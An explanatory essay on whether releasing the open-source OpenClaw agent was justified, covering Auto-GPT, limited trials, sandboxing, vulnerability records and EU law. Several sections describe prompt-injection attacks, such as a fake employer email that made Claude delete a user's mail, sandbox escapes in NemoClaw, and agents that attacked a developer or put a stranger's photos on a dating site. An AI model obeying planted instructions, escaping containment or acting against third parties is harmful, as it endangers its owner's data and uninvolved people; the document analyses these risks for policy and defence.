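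It is much harder to say how soon a rival would have appeared. Steinberger had waited seven months for the AI companies to make an assistant before he built his own, which suggests a rival was at least months away. But by OpenClaw's own account, it was a weekend project that he "prompted into existence", which many other programmers could also have done.

The length of the gap matters less than one might expect. Suppose OpenClaw causes 10 units of harm a month, and that without it another developer would have released a similar agent six months later. (I.e. these numbers are only for illustration.) Over two years, releasing OpenClaw leads to 240 units of harm. If Steinberger holds back, the total depends on what the other developer releases:

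| The later agent | Harm per month | Total over two years | Effect of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same defaults | 10 | 180 | Prevents 60 |
| Safer defaults | 5 | 90 | Prevents 150 |
| Same defaults, stronger model, unprepared users | 14 | 252 | Adds 12 |

Holding back prevents only six months' worth of harm if the later agent has the same defaults, and much more if the later agent is safer. But Steinberger could have got most of that benefit by releasing at once with the safer defaults, which would have cut the harm from 240 units to 120. If the later agent runs on a stronger model and catches people unprepared, holding back makes things slightly worse. Some people expected this problem in 2023, when an earlier open-source agent became famous.

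### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. He presented it as an experiment in getting GPT-4 to work on its own. It had the same permissive licence OpenClaw has now. Users needed a programming environment and a paid OpenAI account to run it.

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The model broke the goals into an ordered list of tasks and carried them out one by one, browsing the web and saving files. It kept notes in an external memory and used the results of each task to revise the list. The basic loop was very close to OpenClaw's, though the agent lacked the chat apps.

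Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub but rarely finished anything difficult. It could gather material for market research or compare headphones, but it also lost track of what it had done, repeated the same task endlessly, made up facts and built on its own mistakes. It couldn't find the right email address for a public figure when a journalist asked for it. Each step also cost money, at least three cents per 1,000 tokens of input and six cents per 1,000 tokens of output, so charges kept adding up when an agent was stuck in a loop.

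In *On AutoGPT* (2023), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summed up AutoGPT's achievements as "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He admitted that this was a bit unfair, since some people liked the software for market research, but the good reports were mostly about things GPT-4 could do without AutoGPT.

Somebody set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humankind on Twitter. Mowshowitz thought Auto-GPT was harmless "for now", and that people would always give agents the worst instructions they could think of.

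Richards wasn't the only person with the idea. Two weeks after he released Auto-GPT, Fortune covered a similar agent in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had created BabyAGI, using GPT-4 to write the code. If Richards had kept Auto-GPT private, people would have played with BabyAGI, which appeared at almost the same time. Since Auto-GPT could also do so little, its marginal risk was probably tiny.

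The comparison also suggests why OpenClaw took off. In 2023, developers had the loop, the tools and the saved memory, but they mainly lacked a model that could stay on task. Once models improved enough, someone was likely to build a useful personal agent, though not necessarily with the sandbox off.

### The early-warning argument

Mowshowitz was glad that people were building agents in 2023. He thought they would certainly turn language models into agents eventually, because asking them not to had already failed. If they waited until the models were strong, the first agents would be highly capable and society would have to deal with them all at once. He called the unused potential that would build up during the wait an "agent overhang". Starting while the models were weak would let agents improve gradually, and their early failures would serve as "fire alarms" that gave everyone a chance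 to correct mistakes.

Investment can also produce an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models and much less on the harnesses around them, so a small effort could later have produced a big jump in capability. Early work on harnesses uses up the easy improvements, which speeds up progress now and slows it somewhat later.

That trade can be worth making even if it brings powerful AI closer. Suppose early work takes away one day of preparation now and adds half a day later. The two cancel out if a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, and the early work helps if a later day is worth more than that. A later day could well be worth more, because safety researchers would have more realistic systems to study and governments would be paying attention. But nobody has measured how much time early work adds later or how much that time is worth, and if the added time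 is small enough, the same reasoning favours waiting.

Supporters of openness also want the public to know what AI can do. A company that underestimates its own agent will probably guard it badly, and a government that has never seen an agent fail has little reason to prepare. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a post about tools for reading and writing with AI, turns this into a formula:

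discourse lag = model capability × (amplification from the best possible interface − amplification from the current one)

"Discourse lag" is the gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do. If a model's capability is 10, and the best interface would triple it while the current one doubles it, the lag is 10 × (3 − 2) = 10. When a new model raises capability to 20, the lag doubles unless interfaces improve too. The quantities are too vague to measure, but the formula explains why the post's author wanted the public to have good tools before the next model arrived.

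The author cared only about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and wrote that somebody using the tool to hack people was "not actually a problem" and might even help by alerting people to unknown dangers. This argument depends heavily on considering only extinction, and someone whose password was stolen may not accept the theft as a useful warning. The post was also about tools that don't act on their own, so its reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that can run commands.

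*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, similarly warns that if AI companies reserve their best models for internal use, AI may advance faster than society can understand or react. This applies only partly to a harness, because a company can use a withheld model to build the next one, whereas Steinberger would have had no such advantage from keeping OpenClaw private. His release may still have shown the public something about agents that people inside the AI companies already knew.

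A developer can also provide some warning without publishing the agent. Researchers could have run most of *Agents of Chaos* on a private copy, and the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people even though OpenAI hadn't released the agents involved. The post on delaying deployment guesses that giving a model to a few outside partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That may be true of surprises few testers would have thought to look for, such as an agent joining a dating site. It is less convincing for the danger of malicious emails, which people in the field already knew about.

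### Three objections

Public demonstrations can encourage people to build powerful AI as well as warn them about it. Tamsin Leake, replying to the post about open tools, leaned towards thinking that the encouragement does more harm than the warning does good. She argued that it takes only one sufficiently capable group saying "wow, AI is powerful, I will try to build some" to cause a disaster, and that the people who got scared would struggle to stop all such groups.

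The post's author later conceded that experiments with open tools can lead to discoveries that make AI itself stronger. One example was getting a model to write out its reasoning, which OpenAI later trained into its o1 model. The author still thought openness reduced discourse lag, but would now release a tool only if it overwhelmingly favoured safety research. OpenClaw would clearly fail that standard, since it helps people with almost anything. *Beware delaying public deployment* also calls faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, though its guess is that the benefits are larger.

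People may also get used to the danger, because watching an agent fail at everything may convince them that the warnings were silly. According to a reader of Mowshowitz's article, the most common trial task on Auto-GPT's Discord server was "make paperclips", a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys humanity.

Mowshowitz's predictions provide a rough test of whether the alarm worked. In April 2023 he wrote that prompt injection would be a major problem for such agents, and that anyone who let one read their email would probably regret it. He expected at least one system to be widely distributed "when it really, really shouldn't have been". These predictions were public two and a half years before OpenClaw, yet Steinberger put his agent on a public Discord server before he had built a sandbox, and many users connected theirs to their email.

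One reader of the article responded by writing a "kill switch" and proposing to add it to Auto-GPT. But in 2026 Summer Yue still had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw.

A defender could say that Auto-GPT was too weak to serve as a proper warning and that OpenClaw was the first strong one. I think this is the best reply available, but if people learn nothing from harmless failures, the early-warning argument depends on releasing agents that hurt someone.

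A published harness gets more powerful whenever someone plugs in a better model. Auto-GPT worked better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and Mowshowitz expected versions running on GPT-5 to be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". A developer who releases a harness after judging it harmless with this year's model can't withdraw it if it proves harmful with next year's.

A newer model doesn't automatically improve a harness. Gas Town, for example, collapsed with a newer Claude model. A better model may also be harder to trick. As models improve, withholding a harness causes a shorter delay, because better models make it easier for someone else to write another. Nakajima was already using GPT-4 to write one in 2023.

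### What happened after OpenClaw

Companies copied OpenClaw very quickly. *How OpenClaw Could Transform Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a suite of products from Tencent, and supporting apps from Alibaba Cloud, Moonshot and Xiaomi. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company in the world needed "an OpenClaw strategy". Leake's worry about builders looks well founded, at least for harnesses. It's less clear that this made the underlying models advance faster.

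Some of the money went into making agents safer, because rivals could attract customers by fixing what frightened people about the original. The Information reported that NVIDIA, Perplexity and Genspark were selling or preparing their own versions. Genspark runs its agent on a separate computer in the cloud, so bad code should do less damage. This protects the user's laptop, but not email accounts connected to the agent.

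OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would remain open source with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote that he next wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" and access to the latest models. He now leads a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs. The release therefore gave Steinberger better resources for safety, but also gave one of the largest AI companies another reason to push agents to everyone.

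Microsoft's change of position is the most interesting case. At Morgan Stanley's technology conference on 4 March 2026 (Morgan Stanley, *Microsoft’s Nadella*), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he couldn't launch OpenClaw because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus", but he also called it "a fantastic innovation" (Constellation Research, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*).

By then Shahine had shown colleagues the assistant he had built on OpenClaw for his family. At the end of March, Microsoft put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to its office software. GeekWire reported that ClawPilot, an internal desktop version, went from 100 daily users to more than 3,000 in a week. At the same time, Microsoft's Defender security team was advising people not to run OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. In early June the company announced Scout, an always-on assistant that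 uses OpenClaw's code (Smith, 2026, *With ‘Autopilots,’ Microsoft Delivers Enterprise-Grade AI Agents Tapping OpenClaw*).

Scout isn't the software that Nadella refused to launch, so this doesn't necessarily show that Microsoft got used to a danger within three months. Microsoft says that it treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted and keeps identities, access tokens and rules outside it. Users have to opt in to nearly every feature and approve every action that changes something, according to Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*. Microsoft first offered Scout as an experiment to enrolled organisations.

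Critics wanted controls like these from OpenClaw, so Microsoft seems to have taken the warning seriously. Some of them will protect users less if people approve requests without reading them, as Claude Code's users often did. Commercial pressure may also work against caution. Reworked describes leaked planning documents that labelled the first phase of the rollout "Make people addicted".

Security companies seem to have taken the warning too. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* calls the software an interesting research project that is safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. This is roughly what the early-warning argument predicts, although Sophos sells protection against such risks and so has a commercial reason to publicize them.

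Companies also paid for security work on OpenClaw itself, beyond the audit and the scanning tools. OpenClaw says that Red Hat assigned a team that includes a core maintainer, and that Tencent's internal security staff now share vulnerabilities directly with the project. Microsoft's engineers contribute code that helps check whether an agent follows an organisation's policies, according to OpenClaw's blog.

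Nobody would have needed to fix OpenClaw if Steinberger had never published it, so this work counts in favour of the release only where it also protects people from other agents, including the rival that would have taken OpenClaw's place. Better methods for scanning skills probably do that, but a patch for one of OpenClaw's chat channels mostly doesn't.

### The world where Steinberger waited

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Steinberger had kept OpenClaw private, and several tempting arguments fail for this reason.

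Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent had all seen OpenClaw before their rival products appeared, and some of them used its code, so the quick arrival of these rivals doesn't prove that someone else would have released the same thing anyway. But we also can't conclude that OpenClaw caused the whole boom, because the better models that made it useful would have helped other developers too.

Waiting would not have prevented all the harm people suffered, because some of them would have installed another agent and lost their data to that instead. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that releasing the software was right, since a risky decision can turn out fine by luck. Microsoft might have put the same controls on a personal agent without OpenClaw's example, because its business customers already expected them.

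Projects that were under way before OpenClaw went viral in late January 2026 would provide better evidence about timing. Dated code and internal company records could show how many developers already had an assistant that ran all the time, took the initiative and had broad access to its owner's accounts. If several were close to releasing one, holding back OpenClaw would have caused only a short delay. If all of them were withholding prototypes they considered too dangerous, the delay might have been long.

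China's restrictions on OpenClaw offer a partial test of whether people would have used other agents if it had been held back. In March 2026 the government moved to keep OpenClaw out of state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Researchers could check whether staff there took up other agents with similar access and how often those agents caused trouble. The test would probably overstate how easily people would have found substitutes, because OpenClaw's success had already filled the market with them.

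The closest comparison for OpenClaw's default settings is NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers from the start. Researchers could match users of the two programs by skill, model and connected accounts, then compare how often they lose data or money. Cautious people are more likely to choose NanoClaw, so even a careful match would make it look somewhat safer than it is. OpenClaw's developers could run a fairer test by turning the sandbox on for a random half of new installations and counting the incidents in each group. This would show how much of the harm came from a setting that Steinberger could have changed before he published anything, though not when a rival would have appeared.

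## What options lie between open release and holding back?

Steinberger had options besides publishing OpenClaw as it was or keeping it private. Developers have tried agents with a small group first, shipped them with risky powers switched off, built narrower versions, and labelled which parts were ready. A developer can also invite outsiders to review the code before publishing it. Each option lowers a different risk, and a developer can combine most of them.

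### Limited trials

In a limited trial, a company gives an agent to selected users or a capped number of users before general release. Anthropic started one in August 2025 for a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. According to *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), Anthropic took 1,000 testers from a waiting list of Max plan subscribers. It wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who didn't have sensitive or safety-critical setups.

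Anthropic had first run its own attacks on the extension, using 123 test cases that covered 29 scenarios. The agent ran in an autonomous mode, in which it asks for approval much less often. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that succeeded without the safeguards, an email that imitated an employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking first. The new safeguards stopped that attack.

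Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. Software released in a limited trial can therefore still have a serious flaw. But Anthropic limited the consequences by having the extension ask before risky actions, except in autonomous mode, and by keeping it off financial sites entirely.

The company's reason for the trial was close to Steinberger's argument from real use. It wrote that internal testing can't reproduce how people actually browse or how malicious content appears in practice. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December. General release followed in 2026, with the results in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Its main test results from the three stages are:

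| Stage and test | Claude model | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, prepared cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General release, stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
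| General release, same attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| General release, same attacks | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. With the November 2025 safeguards, Opus 4.5 looked nearly safe against the first automated attacker but did badly against the professionals' attacks. Zero for Opus 5 means that no attack in the current collection worked, and somebody may well assemble a harder collection. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder.

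The figures also don't show how much the 1,000 testers contributed. Anthropic trains its models on attacks from its own automated systems, hired experts and monitoring of real use, and it doesn't separate their effects.

In January 2025, OpenAI ran a comparable trial by releasing Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A high price keeps the group small, but people who can afford the agent don't necessarily understand it.

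Companies that run such trials can usually monitor how people use the software and cut off access. Claude in Chrome works only with an Anthropic account, so the company can block a user or stop the trial. When the extension approves actions automatically, the safety check can process the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. An open-source developer usually can't monitor use or stop it, because the software runs on other people's machines and needn't send any data back. A small trial also limits the damage from an attack. An attack that hit 1% of users before anyone noticed would affect 10 people in a trial of 1,000, but 1,000 people if 100,000 had installed the agent.

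Users give up some of their privacy under this supervision. According to AI Engineer, Steinberger wanted a personal agent to keep its owner's information under the owner's control, but a company that stores screenshots of someone's browser holds that information itself. Outside researchers also can't read a closed agent's code, though they can still attack the agent.

Closed agents have also had serious weaknesses after release. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker allowed 200 attempts broke through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. The same model resisted every attempt in a coding environment. TechFeed mentions reports of file theft through prompt injection soon after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking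 AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* describes a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that let a planted instruction start password recovery for a user's Gmail account. A company may be able to fix such a flaw quickly for every user, but only after learning about it.

### Safe defaults

Open-source developers can't control who uses their software, but they can set its defaults. The simplest safe default is to leave dangerous capabilities off until someone turns them on. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, Claude in Chrome is off until an administrator enables it, and the administrator can limit it to approved sites, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The advantage over a personal setting is that the employee who wants the convenience isn't the one who accepts the risk for the company.

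A second kind of default controls who may talk to the agent. OpenClaw does this with pairing codes. NanoClaw, a smaller rival, forwards messages from unfamiliar chats to a human for approval, and rejects them if it can't reach anyone authorized to approve them. Under its strictest settings, a rejected message never enters the model's context, so a stranger can't plant an instruction for the agent to read later. This approval step also delays legitimate newcomers.

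Approval by policy is meant to stop people from approving commands without reading them. The owner sets rules in advance, and the software asks for approval only when those rules don't settle the matter. OpenClaw's developers admit that requests for approval "arrive faster than anyone can read them" and that users respond by switching approvals off. The developers want fewer requests, so that each one gets attention.

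To apply such rules, the software has to identify what a command does. A rule against "rm", which deletes files, is useless if the agent can put "rm" inside another command that the rule allows. OpenClaw now looks inside common wrapper commands and highlights what it finds. Its developers have also announced an optional automatic mode in which the rules run first, a reviewer checks low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and a human remains available for the rest. Owners can answer some requests from a chat app, in one case by reacting to an iMessage with a thumbs-up. This is convenient away from the computer, but it also makes it very easy to approve a request without reading it.

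Defaults matter because many people never change them. Gavriel Cohen, the creator of NanoClaw, wrote that most OpenClaw users never turn on its sandbox, though he gave no figures and was promoting a competitor. Safe defaults can also protect people other than the user. Claude in Chrome's pilot version asked the user before publishing anything. The same default in OpenClaw might have helped Scott Shambaugh, although an owner who found the requests annoying could have turned them off.

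### Narrower designs

Users can change a default setting, so some developers have built the restriction into the agent's structure. Cohen (2026) argued in *Don't trust AI agents* that developers should assume an agent will misbehave and contain the damage, instead of relying on better permission checks.

NanoClaw's *Security model* explains how he applied this. Each active session runs in its own container, an environment that the operating system keeps isolated, and NanoClaw deletes the container afterwards. The agent can reach only the folders attached to its container. It can read its own configuration but can't rewrite it to gain more power. To attach extra folders, the owner must first list the permitted ones, and the software always refuses certain locations, such as the usual folder for login keys.

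The agent also doesn't hold any real keys by default. A separate program on the owner's computer adds the key to each outgoing request. A hijacked agent can still use an account through that program, but it can't copy the key and pass it to a thief.

Another setting lets the container reach the internet only through that program. The developer built his whole agent around distrust, but he left this setting off by default because it breaks any tool that needs to connect directly.

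NanoClaw's developers acknowledge that "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." A manipulated agent can post an attacker's words to a team's chat, destroy the files in its workspace, spend money through accounts it is allowed to use, and save bad instructions to its own memory. So the design protects the owner's computer much better than it protects other people. MJ Rathbun was also running in a sandbox when it attacked Shambaugh.

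The containment has failed too. Cohen wrote in February 2026 that the agent "can't escape" its container. In May, NVD's *CVE-2026-7875 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a critical flaw in how NanoClaw handled outgoing attachments. A hijacked agent could use crafted file names or links to make the program outside the container read other files on the owner's computer, and in some cases delete them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) recorded a similar but less severe flaw in June. Both flaws were in the code that moves files across the container's boundary, not in the container itself.

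Cohen had also promoted NanoClaw's small size as a protection. It had about 3,000 lines of code in February, compared with roughly 400,000 for OpenClaw, and he thought a competent developer could review it in an afternoon. The small size makes public review much more practical, but someone still has to do the review, and even careful reviewers miss things.

NanoClaw keeps its core small by leaving features out. To add one, the owner has a coding agent merge new code into their copy and is supposed to review the result. An expert may like this arrangement, but a beginner will probably accept whatever the coding agent writes. Fixes may also be harder to apply because every copy ends up slightly different.

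People wanted a safer alternative. Docker reported 100,000 downloads of NanoClaw by the month after its launch. It also announced a way to run NanoClaw inside small virtual machines, which add another barrier around the container. tl;dr sec's *Securing OpenClaw, Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques of 2025* also lists as alternatives nanobot, which has a core of about 4,000 lines, and IronClaw, which isolates untrusted tools and keeps passwords and keys away from them.

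NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the full OpenClaw inside a runtime called OpenShell. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell denies permissions by default and enforces its rules from outside the agent. The owner can change the rules while the agent runs and read a full record of what the agent did. This keeps OpenClaw's features available to those who need them, but it adds software that users must install and that could have flaws of its own.

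NemoClaw is itself an early open release. NVIDIA (2026) has offered it as a preview since 16 March, calls it "not production-ready", and shares it to gather feedback. In his spring conference talk, Steinberger said he had tested it with an OpenAI security tool and quickly found several ways out of the sandbox. He had an obvious interest in showing that a famous company's barrier was no better than his own, but later reports support him:

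- **April 2026.** NVD's *CVE-2026-24222 Detail* describes how planted text could make the agent read and leak environment variables from the host computer. These are settings that often include passwords and keys.
- **August 2026, OpenShell.** CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) records a sandbox escape with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.
- **August 2026, the model server.** NemoClaw could start a local model server that accepted connections from other machines without a password. Researchers at Oasis Security used a malicious web page to reach the server and add hidden instructions to the model itself, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The instructions persisted into later conversations.

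Steinberger argues that a severity score doesn't show whether real installations are exposed, and the same caution applies to flaws in the rival NemoClaw. An attacker needs a flaw to escape NemoClaw's sandbox, while a standard OpenClaw installation has no sandbox. The model server is a worse failure because NemoClaw's own setup created the opening, and the Oasis researchers didn't have to touch the sandboxed agent.

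### Labelled maturity

A project can also tell users which parts are ready, instead of calling the whole thing experimental. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* (long-term support) describes a public scorecard and a slower series of releases that its developers introduced in 2026. The slower series, called extended-stable, gets a new version once a month. Its first release combined a June version with security and reliability fixes from later versions.

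OpenClaw's *Release process* lists four channels: a regular stable version, a beta for testing, a development version that changes constantly, and extended-stable. Extended-stable covers the gateway and official plugins but not the native apps. If the updater can't verify the exact package it was meant to install, it stops with an error instead of fetching the newest version.

The extended-stable series lowers the risk from hasty changes, but maintainers have to prepare each fix twice. If they publish a fix in the main code first, attackers can study it while extended-stable users wait. The promised support is also short for business software. Each version gets fixes only until the next one appears, with a minimum of one month, so a company still has to upgrade about twelve times a year.

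OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* describes a scorecard that grades 50 broad parts of the product across 280 capability areas. The grades combine quality with completeness, and maintainers base them on unresolved bug reports, comparisons with similar services, test results and their own judgement. They prioritise problems in mature features and want automated tests to cover more than 90% of stable features.

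A scorecard that grades each feature is much more informative than a single warning about beta software. A user might learn that a chat channel is dependable while a new feature still fails often. But the grades mainly measure whether a feature works, so a tool that runs any command could get a high grade for reliably running every command, including an attacker's. The scorecard would be more useful for judging safety if it also listed the worst thing a hijacked agent could do with each feature.

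### Private review before publication

A developer can delay publication while invited researchers examine a working copy of the code, report flaws privately and check the repairs. The developer would then publish the code on a date agreed in advance, ideally with the researchers' findings. This removes some flaws before attackers can read the code, and the fixed date stops a short delay from becoming permanent.

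Clear examples among personal agents are hard to find, and the nearest case involves model weights. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would test a planned open-weight model against its own safety framework, then postponed the release over safety concerns. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes this as a possible precedent but notes that the process was voluntary and had no external oversight. The Centre wants developers to open models in stages as they demonstrate safety, because published weights have "no undo button".

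Staged release suits an agent harness less well. If a developer published a version that only reads email and held back the tool for running commands until after a review, a programmer could write such a tool in an afternoon and add it to the public version. The delay would protect ordinary users, who use the software as published, more than it would hinder someone determined to have the full agent.

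The main difficulty with a security review before release is finding reviewers. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw only after it had become famous, and in November 2025 experts had little reason to study an unknown hobby project for free. Steinberger could have asked a few friends who were professional security testers, or paid for a short review of the riskiest parts, but the findings would have gone out of date quickly.

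### How the options compare

The table compares each option, taken alone, with an open release that carries only a warning. For the middle rows, it assumes the developer publishes the code.

| Option | User selection | Reversibility | Outside review | Protection of third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with a warning | Anyone who ignores or accepts the warning | None for copies already downloaded | Anyone can read the code | Depends on each user's care |
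| Limited trial | A chosen or capped group | The company can end access | Outsiders can attack the agent but usually can't read its code | Fewer agents, and the company can trace and stop them |
| Safe defaults | Anyone | Updates can tighten settings, but users can loosen them | Anyone can read the code | Useful until the user switches the powers on |
| Narrower design | Anyone, though some designs suit experts better | None for copies already downloaded | Easier when the code is short | Limits theft from the host more than harmful messages |
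| Labelled maturity | Users choose a channel for themselves | Maintainers can stop offering a version | Anyone can read the code, but maintainers assign the grades | Indirect, through fewer known flaws |
| Private review first | Invited reviewers, then anyone | Full until publication | Experts first, then everyone | Fewer flaws at launch, but no limit on misuse |

Of these options, a limited trial gives a developer the most control over who uses the software and the best chance of withdrawing it, but a lone hobbyist would struggle to copy Anthropic's. Steinberger could have shared a private version with fifty acquaintances, though he couldn't have made them delete it. He could also have run the agent on his own servers, but he would have had to pay for everyone's use and hold their private data.

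Releasing OpenClaw with safe defaults and containers would have required much less sacrifice than holding it back. NanoClaw, which isolates agents in containers, appeared within about three months of OpenClaw's first version, so this kind of isolation didn't require a large company. OpenClaw would have lost some of the effortless power that made people enthusiastic about it, and perhaps some of its users.

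His control over ClawHub also gave him one power a company would have, while the code stayed open. The maintainers can now mark a specific version of an add-on as quarantined or revoked, and OpenClaw's installer should then refuse to download it from ClawHub. People can still install the same file from elsewhere, but they have to find it themselves.

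## What do laws and authorities expect of developers who give unfinished agents away?

An individual who publishes an agent free of charge has fairly few legal duties. The most detailed rules are in the European Union, where a developer's duties depend mainly on whether they supply the software commercially. Several authorities have warned about OpenClaw, but they have mostly told users what to do.

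### The licence and the people who never accepted it

OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". This wording is meant to rule out every kind of claim, including tort claims, which let people seek compensation from someone they have no contract with.

The disclaimer is a fairly reasonable bargain between a developer and a user. The user pays nothing, can read the code and bears the losses. If Summer Yue's agent had permanently erased her email, the developers would have relied first on the disclaimer. It might not have protected them fully, since many countries don't let people exclude liability for harm they cause deliberately or through gross negligence.

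The disclaimer is much weaker against someone like Scott Shambaugh, who didn't have to download OpenClaw to be attacked by an agent running on it. A licence between a developer and a user can't normally take away a third party's right to sue. To win, though, he would have to show that the developers owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm, even though the agent's owner made several of the decisions that led to it.

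Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, producers of commercial products can't use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, even a customer who accepted the terms. The directive doesn't cover non-commercial open source, but it leaves other national liability rules in place, so someone harmed by an agent given away for free can still try an ordinary negligence claim.

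### When a company may supply unfinished software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027. Article 4(3) lets a company supply unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements, but only for as long as it needs for testing. The company must visibly mark the software as non-compliant and as unavailable for any purpose other than testing.

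In the act's introduction, the European Union adds that the company should assess the risks before releasing a test version and meet the security requirements as far as possible. The company should also deal with flaws people find, and should not force anyone to upgrade to a test version.

OpenClaw's setup warning would probably not meet this standard. The developers called the software "still in beta", but they did not say when the beta would end, and people were using it to manage their lives. But the developers don't need the exception as long as they supply OpenClaw non-commercially.

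NVIDIA may need the testing exemption for NemoClaw, which it has offered as a preview since March 2026. NemoClaw is free, but free software can still count as commercial if the supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's account of guidance that the European Commission published in July. If the preview is still running in December 2027, a regulator could reasonably ask whether 21 months is too long to count as a testing period.

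Since 11 September 2026, the act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The reports go to national security response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duties also cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

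The 24-hour deadline runs from when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. This matters for agents because a company may need time to work out whether an attacker exploited a flaw in its code or only tricked the model. The smallest companies don't face fines for missing the deadline.

### Who can claim compensation

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the producer was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It excludes open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

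Even when a company sells an agent, the directive covers only some of the harm that agents do. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, with exceptions such as property they use only for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally.

A family whose agent deletes its photos could therefore have a claim, while someone whose agent deletes a work inbox probably couldn't. An attacker who copies private messages hasn't destroyed or corrupted them, so the victim would have to rely on data protection law. A client who pays a fraudster after reading a hijacked agent's email has lost money but suffered no property damage. June Chong, whose photos appeared on a dating profile, would probably need a medical diagnosis to claim under the directive. The directive's categories suit harm from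 a faulty appliance much better than harm from an agent that leaks secrets or embarrasses strangers.

Where the directive does apply, a warning gives the company only limited protection. Courts ask whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they must consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A company that labels an agent "experts only" but makes it easy for beginners to install would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee beginners using it. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning.

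The company also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who exploited a defect. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but this is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which is well known in the field. It is harder to say whether an agent that can be tricked counts as defective when every competing agent can be tricked too.

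### The AI Act

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone supplies them for a high-risk use or they fall under the act's bans or transparency rules. It is debatable whether a harness published without a model is an AI system.

A Dutch parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), sets out three ways the act can apply to autonomous assistants. Zwinkels, a member of parliament, asked the government about these assistants after a newspaper called OpenClaw a "disaster waiting to happen", and State Secretary Aerdts answered in April.

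The strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as grading pupils or serving as a medical device. If the supplier can't reduce the risks enough, nobody may use the system for that purpose. A personal assistant that sorts email is not normally considered high-risk.

The act also requires disclosure when an AI system deals directly with people. For example, Aerdts said that if an assistant sends emails or posts comments online by itself, its provider must make clear that people are in contact with an AI. This rule is the most relevant to OpenClaw because the open-source exemption doesn't waive it. A developer could make an agent identify itself by default, but the owner of an open-source copy can remove the disclosure.

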